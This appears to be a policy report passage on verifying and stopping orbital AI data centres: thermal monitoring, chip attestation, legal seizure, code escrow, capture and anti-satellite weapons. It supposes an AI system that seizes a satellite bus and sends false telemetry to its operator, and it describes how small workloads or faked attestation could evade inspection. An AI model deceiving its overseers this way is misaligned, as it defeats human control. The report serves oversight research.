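An operator could try to store the heat instead, for example by melting wax. An hour's work at 250 kW produces 900 MJ of heat. Paraffin absorbs about 200 kJ per kilogram as it melts, so hiding that hour would take about 4.5 tonnes of wax, more than the satellite's estimated mass of 3.6 tonnes.

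Coatings look more promising. Space Daily describes a thin film that hides a satellite from infrared sensors while still letting it shed heat. In one test, coated areas appeared at 21.0 and 30.5 °C, while uncoated areas appeared at 42.2 and 45.5 °C. The film emits less at some infrared wavelengths than at others, so it could hide a satellite from a sensor that covers only a few wavelengths. But the satellite still has to shed its heat, and a telescope that covers the whole infrared range should detect it.

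### Whether anyone could measure it

Researchers have measured satellites' heat since at least the 1980s, though none of the measurements described here was of a data centre. The most direct test is in *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, by Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues. They searched the archive of WISE, a NASA telescope in low Earth orbit that mapped the sky in infrared, and found more than 300 geostationary satellites and rocket bodies that had crossed its images by accident. The operator of one communications satellite gave them its temperature records. The temperature they calculated from WISE's four infrared filters matched the records within the margin of error. It was also consistent with an onboard heater being on, so the team could tell that the satellite still had power.

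In an older attempt, described in *High-Fidelity Simulation of Dynamic Thermal Satellite Signatures with MuSES* by Demars, Packard and colleagues, astronomers used a 3.6 m telescope on Maui to try to tell whether IMAGE, the NASA satellite that fell silent in 2005, was fully operating or on standby. They couldn't, because the temperatures in the two states were too similar.

However, IMAGE ran on a few hundred watts, while AI1's load would change by hundreds of kilowatts. The same telescope on Maui has measured the infrared brightness of ten geostationary satellites to within 4 to 10%. An idle AI1 might give off a tenth or a fifth as much heat as a busy one, so the difference should be obvious even with a 10% error.

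Satellites also look brighter when they are closer. A satellite that sheds 250 kW of heat at a distance of 1,000 km would look about 32,000 times brighter than one that sheds 10 kW from geostationary orbit, 36,000 km away (25 × 36²). The closer satellite would be harder to track, though, because it would cross the sky in minutes.

Outsiders would need a better instrument to see finer detail. Catsamas and colleagues modelled a satellite as two surfaces at different temperatures, its body and its solar panels, and asked whether a distant telescope could distinguish them. The panels' temperature is a second clue to power use, because energy that leaves them as electricity doesn't heat them. Applying the study's heat-balance equation to AI1 suggests that its panels would be about 16 °C cooler when the computers are at full power than when they are off.

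Caddy and colleagues calculate that a WISE-like telescope with eight filters could detect a temperature difference of about 10 °C in a geostationary satellite with an exposure of about five minutes. Detecting a difference of 100 °C, such as when thrusters fire, would take about ten seconds. These estimates assume that random noise is the only source of error. With the real WISE data, calibration errors were so large that the team could fit only a single temperature.

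The telescope also has to be cold, or its own heat spoils the picture. WISE used solid hydrogen to reach −265 °C, and could no longer use its two longest-wavelength filters when the hydrogen ran out. The Melbourne team has flown a small refrigerator on its SpIRIT satellite, but a dedicated telescope for watching satellites is still a design.

A government with a large telescope could therefore probably check now whether a satellite is at full load or nearly idle. This would be especially useful after a shutdown. If the radiator and coolant store about a megajoule of heat per degree, about as much as a tonne of aluminium, the radiator would initially cool by about 15 °C a minute when a 250 kW load stopped. An AI system that had taken over the satellite bus could send its operator false telemetry, but the radiator would stay warm if the system kept computing at full power.

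Small workloads would be harder to detect from the heat a satellite gives off. The eight GPUs needed to hold a one-terabyte model would account for only about 28 kW of a 250 kW load. Heat from the Earth would add roughly 15 to 30 kW to a 160 m² radiator, and heaters that keep the coolant liquid would add more. An observer could therefore easily mistake a satellite running one copy of a dangerous model for an idle one with its heaters on.

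Heat also reveals almost nothing about the type of work. Chips give off the same heat whether they are translating documents or attacking a bank. In a large training run, power use rises and falls every few seconds as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, and a power meter at a data centre on the ground can detect that pattern. In orbit, a one-second pause would change the radiator's temperature by at most about 0.25 °C, far too little for these telescopes to detect.

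### Asking the chips

To learn which software is running, an outsider needs an answer from the chips themselves. In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed report about its own software. The manufacturer first stores a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes. The person checking then sends a random number, and the chip returns:

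report = Sign(secret key; random number, hash)

The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the signature shows that it came from a genuine chip. The checker compares the hash with a list of approved software.

Attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a report on what it is running, works as well over a laser link as in a building. It may be more trustworthy in orbit, because extracting the key usually requires having the chip in a laboratory. NVIDIA (2026) says that the first Starmind satellite will use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin system, and the company has built attestation into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. SpaceX would still have to let outsiders request these reports from the chips.

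SpaceX also plans to make its own AI chips with Tesla. It would then be both the operator under inspection and the manufacturer that vouches for the chips. A dishonest company could issue valid keys to chips that produce false reports, so inspectors would need to watch the keys being created at the factory or have an independent body certify them.

Even a truthful report leaves a lot out. The approved software might be a general program that can load any model, so the hash would have to cover the model's weights too. Even then, the hash would not show what users ask the model to do. Chips that never answer do not appear in the results, but measuring heat can partly check for them. If the radiator is shedding 200 kW and the chips that answer could account for only 50 kW, something else is running.

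Chip owners have also defeated software controls. In 2021 Nvidia released a driver for its RTX 3060 graphics card that halved the card's speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts that users got around the limit with a leaked test version of the driver. Attestation only describes what a card does and doesn't restrict it, but like the driver's limit, it depends on the manufacturer protecting its software and keys.

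A report from one satellite may also cover only a fragment of a job. The University of Virginia's NSDPI notes in *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) that operators can split sensitive data across many satellites, which limits what a thief learns by breaking into one. An inspector with access to only a few satellites faces the same limit.

### Whether a building would be easier to hide

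The usual reply to the lawyers' complaint is that a constellation is in plain view, while a data centre on the ground can be underground or in an unmarked warehouse. A rack that draws 250 kW fits in a basement. Its owner can buy power from the grid and release the heat into a river, or through cooling units placed among those of other buildings. In orbit, the same rack needs solar panels and a radiator that make the satellite about 70 m wide, and other governments can detect the rocket launch that takes it there.

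Splitting the work among small satellites would make it easier to hide, but only on a small scale. Google's Suncatcher satellite produces about a kilowatt and would be hard to tell from an ordinary Earth-imaging satellite without inside information, but an operator would need about a million of them to reach a gigawatt. A company that already runs a large internet constellation would have better cover. The Virginia report uses a figure of 27 kW for one of Starlink's current satellites, so a gigawatt would take about 37,000 satellites of that power. SpaceX has about 11,000 Starlink satellites, and most of their power presumably goes to serving customers.

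The reply is convincing about the amount of hardware. A treaty that capped each country's computing power would probably be easier to verify in orbit than on the ground. But the reply doesn't resolve the lawyers' questions about what the hardware does with people's data and whether the AI system on it follows the rules. To find out, they need the operator's cooperation or chips they can trust.

Visibility helps most when the hardware belongs to another state (situation E), because outsiders have few other ways to check. China launched a satellite called Supercomputing-1 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. American inspectors have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, wherever it is, but they can photograph a Chinese satellite and measure its heat without permission.

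## Can a data centre in orbit be seized or taken over?

A court or government can seize an orbital data centre by forcing its operator to give it up. Someone else can take it over by obtaining the command codes, meaning the secret keys that authenticate commands and the technical data needed to use them. A spacecraft can also capture the satellite. Only capture requires reaching the hardware, and spacecraft have captured satellites only a few times, with the owner's agreement.

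### Who has authority over a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) sets the basic rules. Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. The companies' activities "require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government must keep supervising a satellite after licensing it.

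Under Article VIII, the state that lists a satellite on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it, so that state's law applies to the satellite, much as a country's law applies to ships that fly its flag. Going into orbit does not change who owns the satellite.

Other states have no such authority. Article II bars countries from claiming sovereignty in space, so an American satellite does not come under Indian law when it passes over India. If a foreign government captured the satellite and brought it down on its own soil, Article VIII would require it to return the satellite. Under Article IX, a state must also consult others before doing anything in space that it expects to interfere harmfully with their peaceful activities. The UN Charter still applies under the treaty, so a state acting in self-defence might have grounds to override these rules, but a foreign court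 would not.

A company has some choice over which state gets this authority. Only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. If an American company launched from New Zealand, the two governments would have to agree which of them registered the satellite. Launching from the foreign sites that Leicht describes could therefore change which country's courts have jurisdiction. The United States would probably still have to supervise an American company under Article VI, because governments generally treat their own companies' work in space as a national activity.

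The treaty binds governments, but an official's power to give orders to a company has to come from national law. In the United States, Congress has divided that power among several agencies, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) explains. The FCC controls radio frequencies, the Department of Commerce regulates private imaging satellites, and the Department of Transportation regulates launches and re-entries. No agency is responsible for supervising computing in orbit. The Obama administration wanted Transportation to oversee new kinds of space activity, while Republicans in Congress preferred Commerce and almost passed a bill in 2018. A Biden administration proposal stalled in 2023.

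Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president a stronger power. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can close radio stations or put them under a government department's control, with compensation for the owners. This should cover a satellite's radio, but it is unclear whether it extends to laser links or the computers on board.

### Whether satellites are beyond the courts

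Courts often take property from its owner without physically seizing it. A court in the state of registry could order the company to transfer its satellites, appoint someone else to run the company, or let police search the control centre for the command codes. Managers who disobeyed would risk fines and jail. Sharma's claim in JURIST that "a terrestrial court cannot seize an orbital server" is therefore true only of physical seizure.

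Sharma also writes that Article VI requires the "Launching State" to supervise, but the treaty's phrase is "appropriate State Party". For an American satellite launched from Texas, both terms refer to the United States. For one launched from New Zealand, Sharma's wording could suggest that the United States had no duty to supervise its own company.

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that the skies could become "a tax haven for data". Orbit has no government to pass lenient laws, and a registered satellite stays under the law of the state that registered it. The risk is therefore that a lenient state with a launch site could attract data centres, as some countries attract ship registrations.

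An executive of the space company Aetherflux wants to rely on registries even more. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* sets out the proposal, which would exempt satellites from the data laws of the countries they pass over. In return, operators would have to prove by cryptographic attestation that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The rule would make it clearer whose courts could order a shutdown, but it would weaken the regulators in India and Europe whose authority Sharma wants to protect.

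Foreign governments can still act against anything the operator has on their territory. China, for example, has command and tracking infrastructure across Africa and South America, according to the University of Virginia's NSDPI. A host government could close a station or send in the police, but without the keys needed to command the satellites, it could only interrupt the link.

| Who | Lawful means | Main limit |
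|---|---|---|
| State of registry | Orders to stop the computers or hand over the codes | Gaps in national law, and an operator that disobeys |
| State where the operator has staff, money or ground stations | Fines, warrants, closing stations | No jurisdiction over the satellite |
| State that the satellite passes over | None from the overflight alone | No sovereignty in space |
| Lender | Rights under its contract, which a court can enforce | Does not hold the codes |

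Governments often get what they want without seizing anything. During the conflict between Iran and the United States, the US government pressured satellite companies into halting sales of images of the region, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. The companies cooperated and kept their hardware, as in the Fable case.

The outcome is much less clear if an operator refuses (situation C). *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026), by the law firm Foley Hoag, describes satellite law as relatively mature but partly untested. Police could take the devices that store the keys, but the devices might not work without a password or several employees' approval. If the operator had already changed the keys and hidden the new ones, the satellites could keep computing even if a court jailed its managers.

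### Why lenders want the chips on Earth

Lenders also need a way to control hardware they cannot reach. If a borrower stops paying for an aircraft, the lender can repossess it at an airport, but there is no comparable way to repossess chips in orbit.

The question of seizure came up in November 2026, when SpaceX arranged about $43 billion of financing for Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, a separate trust buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years, and SpaceX must keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete. If SpaceX defaults, the lenders will want to take the chips back and sell them.

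SpaceX's lenders tried to stop it from launching its AI chips into space, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Lenders Reportedly Do Not Want Musk’s $40B AI Chips*. SpaceX has said it will use the chips only on Earth, but it is unclear whether the signed agreement requires this.

Thomas points out in *SpaceX Wants AI Data Centers in Space* that the resale value of chips in orbit might depend on finding a buyer who can operate the whole spacecraft. A lender could own all 72 GPUs on an AI1 satellite and still depend on SpaceX's power supply, cooling and command keys to use them.

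The lenders' caution is good evidence that owning a satellite's chips is of little use without control of the satellite. It is weaker evidence about a government's power to stop an AI system. Unlike a lender, a government can jail people, and it doesn't need working hardware to sell if it only wants the computers off.

### What happened to Iridium

Iridium, a satellite telephone company, shows how a satellite network can change hands without anyone physically reaching the satellites. It went bankrupt in August 1999, less than a year after starting service. The network had cost $5 billion, but the company's creditors had no practical way to recover the satellites. Motorola, which had built the network and operated the satellites, prepared to bring them down to burn up in the atmosphere.

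In December 2000, a group of investors bought Iridium for $25 million, or half a cent for every dollar spent on the network. A $72 million contract with the Pentagon helped to save it. The buyers took over a working system, and a contractor with trained staff kept the satellites under control. In June 2026, the rocket company Rocket Lab agreed to buy Iridium for about $8 billion, including debt.

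Iridium's bankruptcy suggests that courts can dispose of property in orbit, because a bankruptcy court in New York approved the sale of its satellites. More recently, the satellite operator Ligado entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US in January 2025, according to Space Intel Report. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps running under a court's supervision, usually with its existing managers in charge, and creditors usually cannot take its property while the case continues. The command codes would therefore probably stay with the same staff.

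Liquidation is more dangerous. A court-appointed trustee takes over the company's property and may abandon anything that costs more to keep than it is worth. If a data centre has no buyer, this could lead to situation D, in which the satellites are still computing and nobody is in charge. In a 1986 case about contaminated oil, the US Supreme Court ruled that a trustee cannot abandon property in breach of laws that protect the public from an identified hazard. A court might apply the same reasoning to a dangerous AI system in orbit, but only if such a law applied to it.

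Mak's *When the EU Insolvency Framework Meets Outer Space* argues that the EU's main insolvency regulation is badly suited to satellites. Its special rule for registered property covers land, buildings, ships and aircraft, but not spacecraft. The launching state remains liable for damage that a bankrupt company's satellite causes, so governments have a financial reason to make sure that somebody takes over the controls, even if no AI system is misbehaving.

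### Giving someone else the codes

Governments tried to solve the lenders' problem in 2012 with an international agreement, the Space Assets Protocol. It would let a lender and a borrower agree in advance that the lender will receive a satellite's command codes if the borrower defaults. Thomas reports that the protocol cannot take effect until ten countries have joined and a registry is working. Only Paraguay and the Democratic Republic of Congo have joined, and the United States has not signed it.

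Even if the protocol had more members, the new controller would still need antennas, trained staff and a licence to transmit. Export controls could also stop an American company from sending the codes to a foreign lender.

Alex S. Li, a space law researcher, has proposed a version for orbital data centres. Before launch, an operator would set money aside and place its command codes in escrow, with an independent party that releases them only under agreed conditions. If the operator went bankrupt, a caretaker would receive the codes and use the money to run the satellites until a buyer appeared.

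Li's plan would help most with an abandoned data centre, because it provides both the codes and the money to use them. But the caretaker's main job would be to preserve the satellites' value for lenders, which could mean keeping the computers running. If the AI system on board were dangerous, the caretaker would also need clear authority to cut the payload's power, even if the lenders lost money as a result.

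To cover a solvent operator that defies the government, the agreement would have to make a court order, as well as bankruptcy, grounds for releasing the codes. It would also have to stop the operator from making the codes useless. Operators change their keys for good security reasons, and an old copy would not work. The escrow holder could check its copy by regularly sending a harmless test command through an independent antenna.

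Every extra copy of the codes is also another target for thieves. A US congressional commission reported in 2011 that intruders had completed every step needed to command NASA's Terra satellite in 2008, although they sent no commands. An escrow holder with the codes for thousands of AI satellites would attract capable attackers, possibly including AI systems. Putting only the separate key that cuts the payload's power in escrow would be safer. That key would be of little use to lenders, but it would let a government stop the computing.

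Li suggests adding these safeguards to the Office of Space Commerce's voluntary certification. The office has picked four companies from close to 40 submissions to help develop the certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Office of Space Commerce Picks 4 for Certification Pilot*. The four include the orbital computing companies Starcloud and Cowboy Space, but not SpaceX.

The certification would be a weak way to impose escrow. The pilot is non-binding, and the FCC and the FAA can decide whether to consider a certificate, according to National Law Review's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The commerce secretary has also promised applicants a "presumption of approval", which makes expensive conditions unlikely. Lenders may be able to do more, because they can refuse to finance satellites without escrow, but that would not affect a company that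 paid for its satellites itself.

### Capturing a satellite

Even without the codes, someone might still use another spacecraft to take hold of the satellite. The clearest commercial example is MEV-1, built by the American company Northrop Grumman. In February 2020 it docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite running low on fuel, about 300 km above geostationary orbit. MEV-1 pushed a probe into the nozzle of the satellite's main engine, gripped it, and pulled the two spacecraft together. It then steered Intelsat 901, which returned to service and worked for about five more years.

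In January 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to an orbit about 3,000 km above the geostationary belt. The dead satellite could not steer to help with the docking, so the mission was closer to capturing a data centre that had stopped following commands. But the satellite could not resist capture either, and China owned both spacecraft.

In November 1984, the crew of the space shuttle Discovery brought back two communications satellites from low Earth orbit, Palapa B2 and Westar 6, whose motors had left them in useless orbits. Insurers had taken ownership of the satellites after paying the owners' claims, and they hired NASA to retrieve the satellites and later resold them. This is probably the closest anyone has come to repossessing a satellite. Controllers on the ground helped by lowering the satellites' orbits and slowing their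 spin before the shuttle arrived.

A working Starmind satellite might fire its thrusters to evade capture, and its large panels could break during the attempt and scatter debris. It may also have nothing suitable to grip. Starlink satellites use small electric thrusters without the large nozzle that MEV-1 held on to, and AI1 may do the same. Docking would not give a captor the command keys, so it could move the satellite or cut off its power but not operate its computers.

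The larger difficulty is the number of satellites. If k spacecraft each need a time τ for one capture, capturing N satellites takes:

t = Nτ/k

For the 4,000 satellites of a one-gigawatt data centre, assuming that every capture succeeds:

| Time per capture | 10 spacecraft | 100 spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.7 years | About 9 months |
| One day | 13 months | 40 days |

Even a week is optimistic. MEV-1 docked more than four months after launch, though it spent much of that time climbing to its target. To keep a satellite shut down, a captor would have to damage its power supply or push it out of orbit. If the captor only turned the solar panels away from the Sun and left, the satellite could turn them back.

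Pushing a satellite down from 725 km means slowing it by about 190 m/s. For a 3.6-tonne satellite and a captor of one tonne, with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the fuel is:

4.6 t × (1 − e^(−0.19/3)) ≈ 0.28 t

All 4,000 satellites would take about 1,100 tonnes, not counting the fuel the capturing spacecraft need to climb back. That is more than seven Starship flights at 150 tonnes each. If SpaceX were the company refusing to stop, the government would be relying on the company's own rockets to capture the satellites.

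Capture is much more plausible for a few large machines. Starcloud's proposed design would need only 25 docked modules of 40 MW each to reach a gigawatt. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes designs with standard mechanical, power and cooling connections, so that failed parts can be replaced in orbit. A government's spacecraft could also dock using those connections, and a robot that can swap a broken computing unit could presumably remove a working one.

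## Can a data centre in orbit be disabled or destroyed by force?

A government that can neither command nor capture a satellite can still attack it. Four countries have shown they can destroy a single satellite within minutes, but none could quickly destroy thousands with missiles. The only weapon that might disable a whole constellation within days is a nuclear weapon detonated in space, which would also disable most of the world's other satellites.

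An anti-satellite weapon is any means of disabling or destroying a satellite, from a missile to a radio jammer. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, published by the non-profit Secure World Foundation, covers 13 countries developing these weapons. It finds that countries at war have so far used only the non-destructive kinds. Those mostly interrupt communication, and a satellite that cannot communicate may keep computing.

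### Missiles

A direct-ascent missile climbs from the ground and releases a small homing vehicle into the satellite's path. The vehicle carries no explosive, because its speed supplies the energy:

E = ½mv²

At a closing speed of 8 km/s, each kilogram of a kill vehicle carries 32 MJ of kinetic energy, more than seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats a collision as catastrophic if it delivers at least 40 kJ per kilogram of the object hit. For a 3.6-tonne satellite like SpaceX's AI1, that is 144 MJ, which a 4.5 kg kill vehicle could deliver by hitting the body squarely. Real kill vehicles weigh a dozen kilograms or more. The collision would permanently destroy the chips and the drives that hold the model's weights.

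Countries with advanced missile defences already have most of the technology needed to shoot down a satellite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, a missile can usually lift its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 km could reach about 1,000 km. That is roughly the highest altitude in SpaceX's Starmind licence. A satellite is also an easier target than a warhead, because it follows a predictable path and releases no decoys.

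The satellite could not get out of the missile's way, because the missile's flight takes only 5 to 15 minutes and a large satellite with electric thrusters accelerates very slowly. Even assuming a generous one newton of thrust, a 3.6-tonne satellite would move about 110 m in 15 minutes, and the homing vehicle could easily correct for that.

Each of the four countries has tested such a missile on one of its own satellites. The table lists each country's most recent destructive test, with approximate altitudes.

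| Test | Altitude | Debris large enough to track |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 pieces |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 pieces |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | 57 pieces still in orbit after four months |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces |

How long the debris lasts depends mainly on altitude. Debris from the Chinese test is expected to stay in orbit for decades, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The American and Indian tests were low enough for drag to clear most of the debris fairly soon. By the foundation's count, 2,773 of the 6,904 pieces catalogued from all four countries' tests were still in orbit in early 2026.

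The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the missile China tested in 2007 has since become an operational weapon against satellites in low Earth orbit. No state has fired an anti-satellite missile at another state's satellite.

### Attacks by other spacecraft

A co-orbital weapon is a spacecraft that approaches its target in orbit and then rams, grabs or jams it, or fires something at it. China towed a dead navigation satellite in 2022, using skills that would also work for an attack.

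Russia has launched probable prototypes of anti-satellite weapons into low Earth orbit in five different years since 2017, according to the US Space Force. The four most recent entered orbits matching those of American national security satellites. In May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine, so private ownership offers little protection.

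The United States has such weapons too. On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that his department had deployed "space control weapons" in orbit, as Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*. He would not give their type or number. The Space Force says its aim is deterrence, according to Dinner (2026) in *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*.

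These spacecraft are few, and each may take days to reach a target. In *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (2025), Zachary Burdette, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, reports that fewer than a dozen Chinese satellites have performed the manoeuvres that would be most useful in an attack.

Chinese researchers have simulated a much faster method, in which 99 satellites came close to about 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours. At that rate, they could pass all 4,000 satellites of a one-gigawatt data centre in about 34 hours. But disabling a satellite is much harder than passing it. If two orbits cross at 30 degrees, the spacecraft pass each other at about 3.9 km/s and stay within 100 km of each other for less than a minute. That is far too fast to grab the target, so an attacker would need a beam weapon that worked almost at once and could fire many times.

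### Lasers and microwaves

Existing laser weapons mainly threaten satellites' cameras. A weak beam dazzles a camera's sensor while the satellite passes overhead, and a stronger one can damage the sensor permanently. Since 2018, Russia has given its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions to hide the missiles' movements from satellites. China has several ground-based lasers that can damage sensors.

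A data centre does not need to photograph the Earth, so dazzling would hurt it less than it would hurt a spy satellite. It probably has star trackers, the small cameras that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. Blinding them could make it harder to aim the satellite's communication lasers and solar panels, but its other sensors might keep it steady.

A more powerful laser could attack the structure itself. The US Space Force thinks that China could have such weapons by the mid-to-late 2020s. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D spreads at distance d to a spot about this wide:

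w = 2.44 λd/D

An infrared laser with a wavelength of one micrometre and a one-metre mirror would produce a spot about 2.4 m wide at a distance of 1,000 km. At a power of 100 kW, it would light the spot about 16 times as strongly as the Sun does, enough to heat a thin dark panel to nearly 400 °C. That could ruin solar cells or burst a coolant line in the radiator, and without coolant the chips would shut down within seconds. These figures ignore the atmosphere, which would blur the beam and weaken it considerably.

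Such a laser would make little debris and could fire repeatedly, but it can hit only one satellite at a time. A ring of satellites at 725 km would be in view from a site near the equator for about five hours a day. If each target took one minute, the laser could attack almost 300 satellites a day, or 4,000 in two weeks of perfect weather. Nobody has publicly shown that they have a laser capable of this.

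A high-power microwave weapon would attack the electronics more directly. Its pulse enters through antennas and gaps in the metal casing and causes currents that can disrupt or burn out chips. But a microwave beam widens much more with distance than a laser beam does. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the beam from the same one-metre dish would be 30,000 times as wide as the laser's, so the weapon would probably have to be on a spacecraft near the target. No country is publicly known to have tested such a weapon against a satellite in orbit.

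### Jamming and hacking

A jammer interferes with a radio signal by transmitting noise. It can target the satellite's receiver (uplink jamming) or a receiver on the ground (downlink jamming). Downlink jamming is often easier because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a satellite is 725 km from the receiver and a jammer of equal power is 10 km from it, the jammer's signal arrives about 5,000 times as strong (72.5²). Antennas that receive from only one direction remove much of this advantage.

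Jamming is common in war because it leaves no debris and ends when the jammer is switched off. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that Iran used a related technique during protests in January 2026, when it fed false signals to Starlink terminals and briefly cut off its population's internet access.

Jamming an orbital data centre cuts its communication but does not stop its computation. The chips still have power and cooling, so they can keep working on any task already on board. Radio noise also has no effect on the laser links between satellites. Isolating Starmind would mean jamming Starlink's radio links to the ground in every region where Starmind might find a terminal. Burdette notes that about eleven Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at any moment, so even one region would require several jammers that can track moving targets.

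If the operator is trying to stop its own AI system (situation B), jamming might also block the operator's stop command. The satellite's command-loss timer might then cut power to the computers, but probably only after several days.

A cyberattacker who breaks into the control network could stop the computing by sending the shutdown command. If 4,000 satellites share a network, shutting them all down is almost as easy as shutting down one. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. Russia successfully attacked the satellite company Viasat in 2022, but attacks on SpaceX have achieved little since, according to Burdette. A government could not count on breaking into a well-defended network during an emergency.

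### A nuclear explosion in space

Having many satellites offers much less protection against a nuclear weapon. On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device about 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Starfish Prime test. Only about two dozen satellites were working at the time, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016) cites an early survey that found radiation damage to six satellites. Another count puts the losses at seven within months.

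Most of them failed because the radiation ruined their solar cells. The satellites that failed included Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test. Canada's Alouette 1 launched that September and reportedly suffered no harm, because its designers had allowed for a 40% loss of solar power.

The explosion does its damage in two stages. It first releases a burst of X-rays, whose energy per square metre at distance R is:

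Φ = fY/4πR²

Here Y is the energy of the explosion and f is the share released as X-rays, about 0.7. For a one-megaton explosion (4.2 × 10¹⁵ J), Φ falls to 40 J/m² about 2,400 km from it. Petersen and colleagues assume that any satellite receiving at least that much fails permanently. The Earth and its atmosphere shield satellites on the far side, so in their main scenario the explosion disables only 2.9% of satellites in low Earth orbit.

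The second stage is slower and reaches much further. The bomb's radioactive remains give off fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in a belt around the planet. Satellites then absorb radiation every time they cross the belt.

Petersen and colleagues calculated this dose along the orbits of about 13,300 satellites after a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic. They assumed that a satellite fails after 40,000 rad behind 2 mm of aluminium. On that assumption, a quarter of the satellites would fail within a day, 78% within three days and 98% within a week. When they tripled the tolerance to 120,000 rad, 72% would still fail within a week and 97% within 15 days.

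A smaller bomb works more slowly. A 100-kiloton bomb took about a month to disable 90% of the satellites at the lower tolerance. A 10-kiloton bomb disabled 92% within a year at the lower tolerance but only 19% at the higher one.

The calculation assumes an explosion at a location where the belt would be especially strong. The same explosion over parts of the Indian Ocean would produce no lasting belt. The calculation also applies one failure threshold to every satellite, although real satellites vary. The result is an untestable estimate of what a well-placed bomb could do.

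Orbital data centres might fare differently from the satellites in the model, because the 10 mm of aluminium in Forethought's design should stop most of these electrons before they reach the chips. But solar cells cannot sit behind that much metal, so the computers might lose power before the radiation destroyed the chips. Sun-synchronous satellites would be among the first to fail after an explosion 2,000 km up, according to Defense One (2024), because they repeatedly cross the affected parts of the magnetic field.

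The US Space Force says that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denies planning to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, but in 2024 it vetoed a UN resolution reaffirming the ban.

A nuclear explosion would be far out of proportion for a government that only wants to stop one AI system. It would disable the government's own satellites, and a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 500 km could also send a damaging electromagnetic pulse across much of a continent. The resulting radiation belt might damage replacement satellites as well, since electrons from the Starfish Prime nuclear test lasted for several years.

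### One satellite, 4,000 or 100,000

Leicht calls space "offence-dominant", meaning that attackers have the advantage, because nobody can hide a satellite or put it in a bunker. But Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud, thinks data centres would be safer in space than on the ground, because the work would be spread over so many satellites that losing a few would hardly matter (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026, *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand*).

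Burdette studied a similar question, whether China could deny the United States the use of its satellites in a war over Taiwan. He examined which orbits missiles, co-orbital spacecraft, jammers, lasers and cyberattacks can each reach, how many satellites they can attack, and how fast. He concluded that China could probably degrade American satellite services but not eliminate them.

He found that the pace of interception was a serious limit. If China intercepted ten satellites a day, he calculated, it would need almost two years to destroy SpaceX's satellites alone. During the Cold War, the US military aimed for only 6 to 10 intercepts a week. Starlink has grown since he wrote. *Fuel as Identity* (2026), a study of attacks on laser links, counted 9,868 Starlink satellites in their working orbits in October 2026. Destroying that many at ten a day would take about 2.7 years.

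In the Lawfare article *Why the United States Should Not Fear a Space Pearl Harbor* (2025), Burdette gives a lower figure for the less ambitious goal of seriously degrading Starlink, which then had more than 7,600 satellites. Doing so would probably take at least hundreds of strikes over several months.

The same arithmetic applies to orbital data centres. The table's assumptions are ten intercepts a day, a 90% chance of success for each missile, and a cost of $5–11 million per missile, which is Burdette's rough estimate for the Chinese type. The last row uses the 30 to 50 satellites that SpaceX might fit on one Starship.

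| | 1 satellite | 4,000 satellites (about 1 GW) | 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destroy all | Minutes | 400 days | 27 years |
| Missiles needed | 1 or 2 | About 4,400 | About 111,000 |
| Cost of the missiles | $5–22 million | $22–49 billion | $0.6–1.2 trillion |
| Starship flights to replace all | 1 | 80–133 | 2,000–3,333 |

Leicht is clearly right about a single satellite, but to destroy 4,000, an attacker would need far more missiles than any country is known to have. China's stock is not public, but Burdette doubts that it has kept up with the number of satellites. The United States has long kept 44 of its largest ground-based interceptors and probably has a few hundred of the smaller type that it used in 2008.

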